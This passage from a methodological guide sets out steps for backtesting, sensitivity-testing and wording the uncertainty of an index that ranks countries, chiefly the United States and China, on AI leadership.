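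3. **Test the weights on the past.** Pick a date such as the end of 2022, use only data that people had then, and predict the leader and the capability lag at the end of 2025. Compare the result with two simple rivals, "nothing changes" and "the country with the most compute leads". Scoring the forecasts as probabilities helps. If an index gave China a 70 percent chance of leading and it didn't, the squared error is 0.49; a forecast of 10 percent would have cost 0.01. An indicator that can't beat "nothing changes" should get little weight, however plausible the case for it. With so few dates and countries, a good result should raise confidence only slightly.

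4. **Vary everything that rests on judgement.** Calculate the break-even weight, then repeat the ranking with another talent measure, a higher and a lower compute estimate, and all three ways of combining scores. If the order stays the same, the argument about weights doesn't matter for that question. If it changes, report which assumption changed it.

5. **State the uncertainty in words that a reader can use.** For the current figures, an analyst could write: "The United States ranks first unless talent has more than about 91 percent of the weight. Counting researchers by first degree lowers that figure to 57 percent. We have not been able to test either weight properly, and we would change our view if China's share of new compute rose above a third." The threshold in the last sentence is the analyst's own choice, but stating it in advance makes it harder to explain away later.
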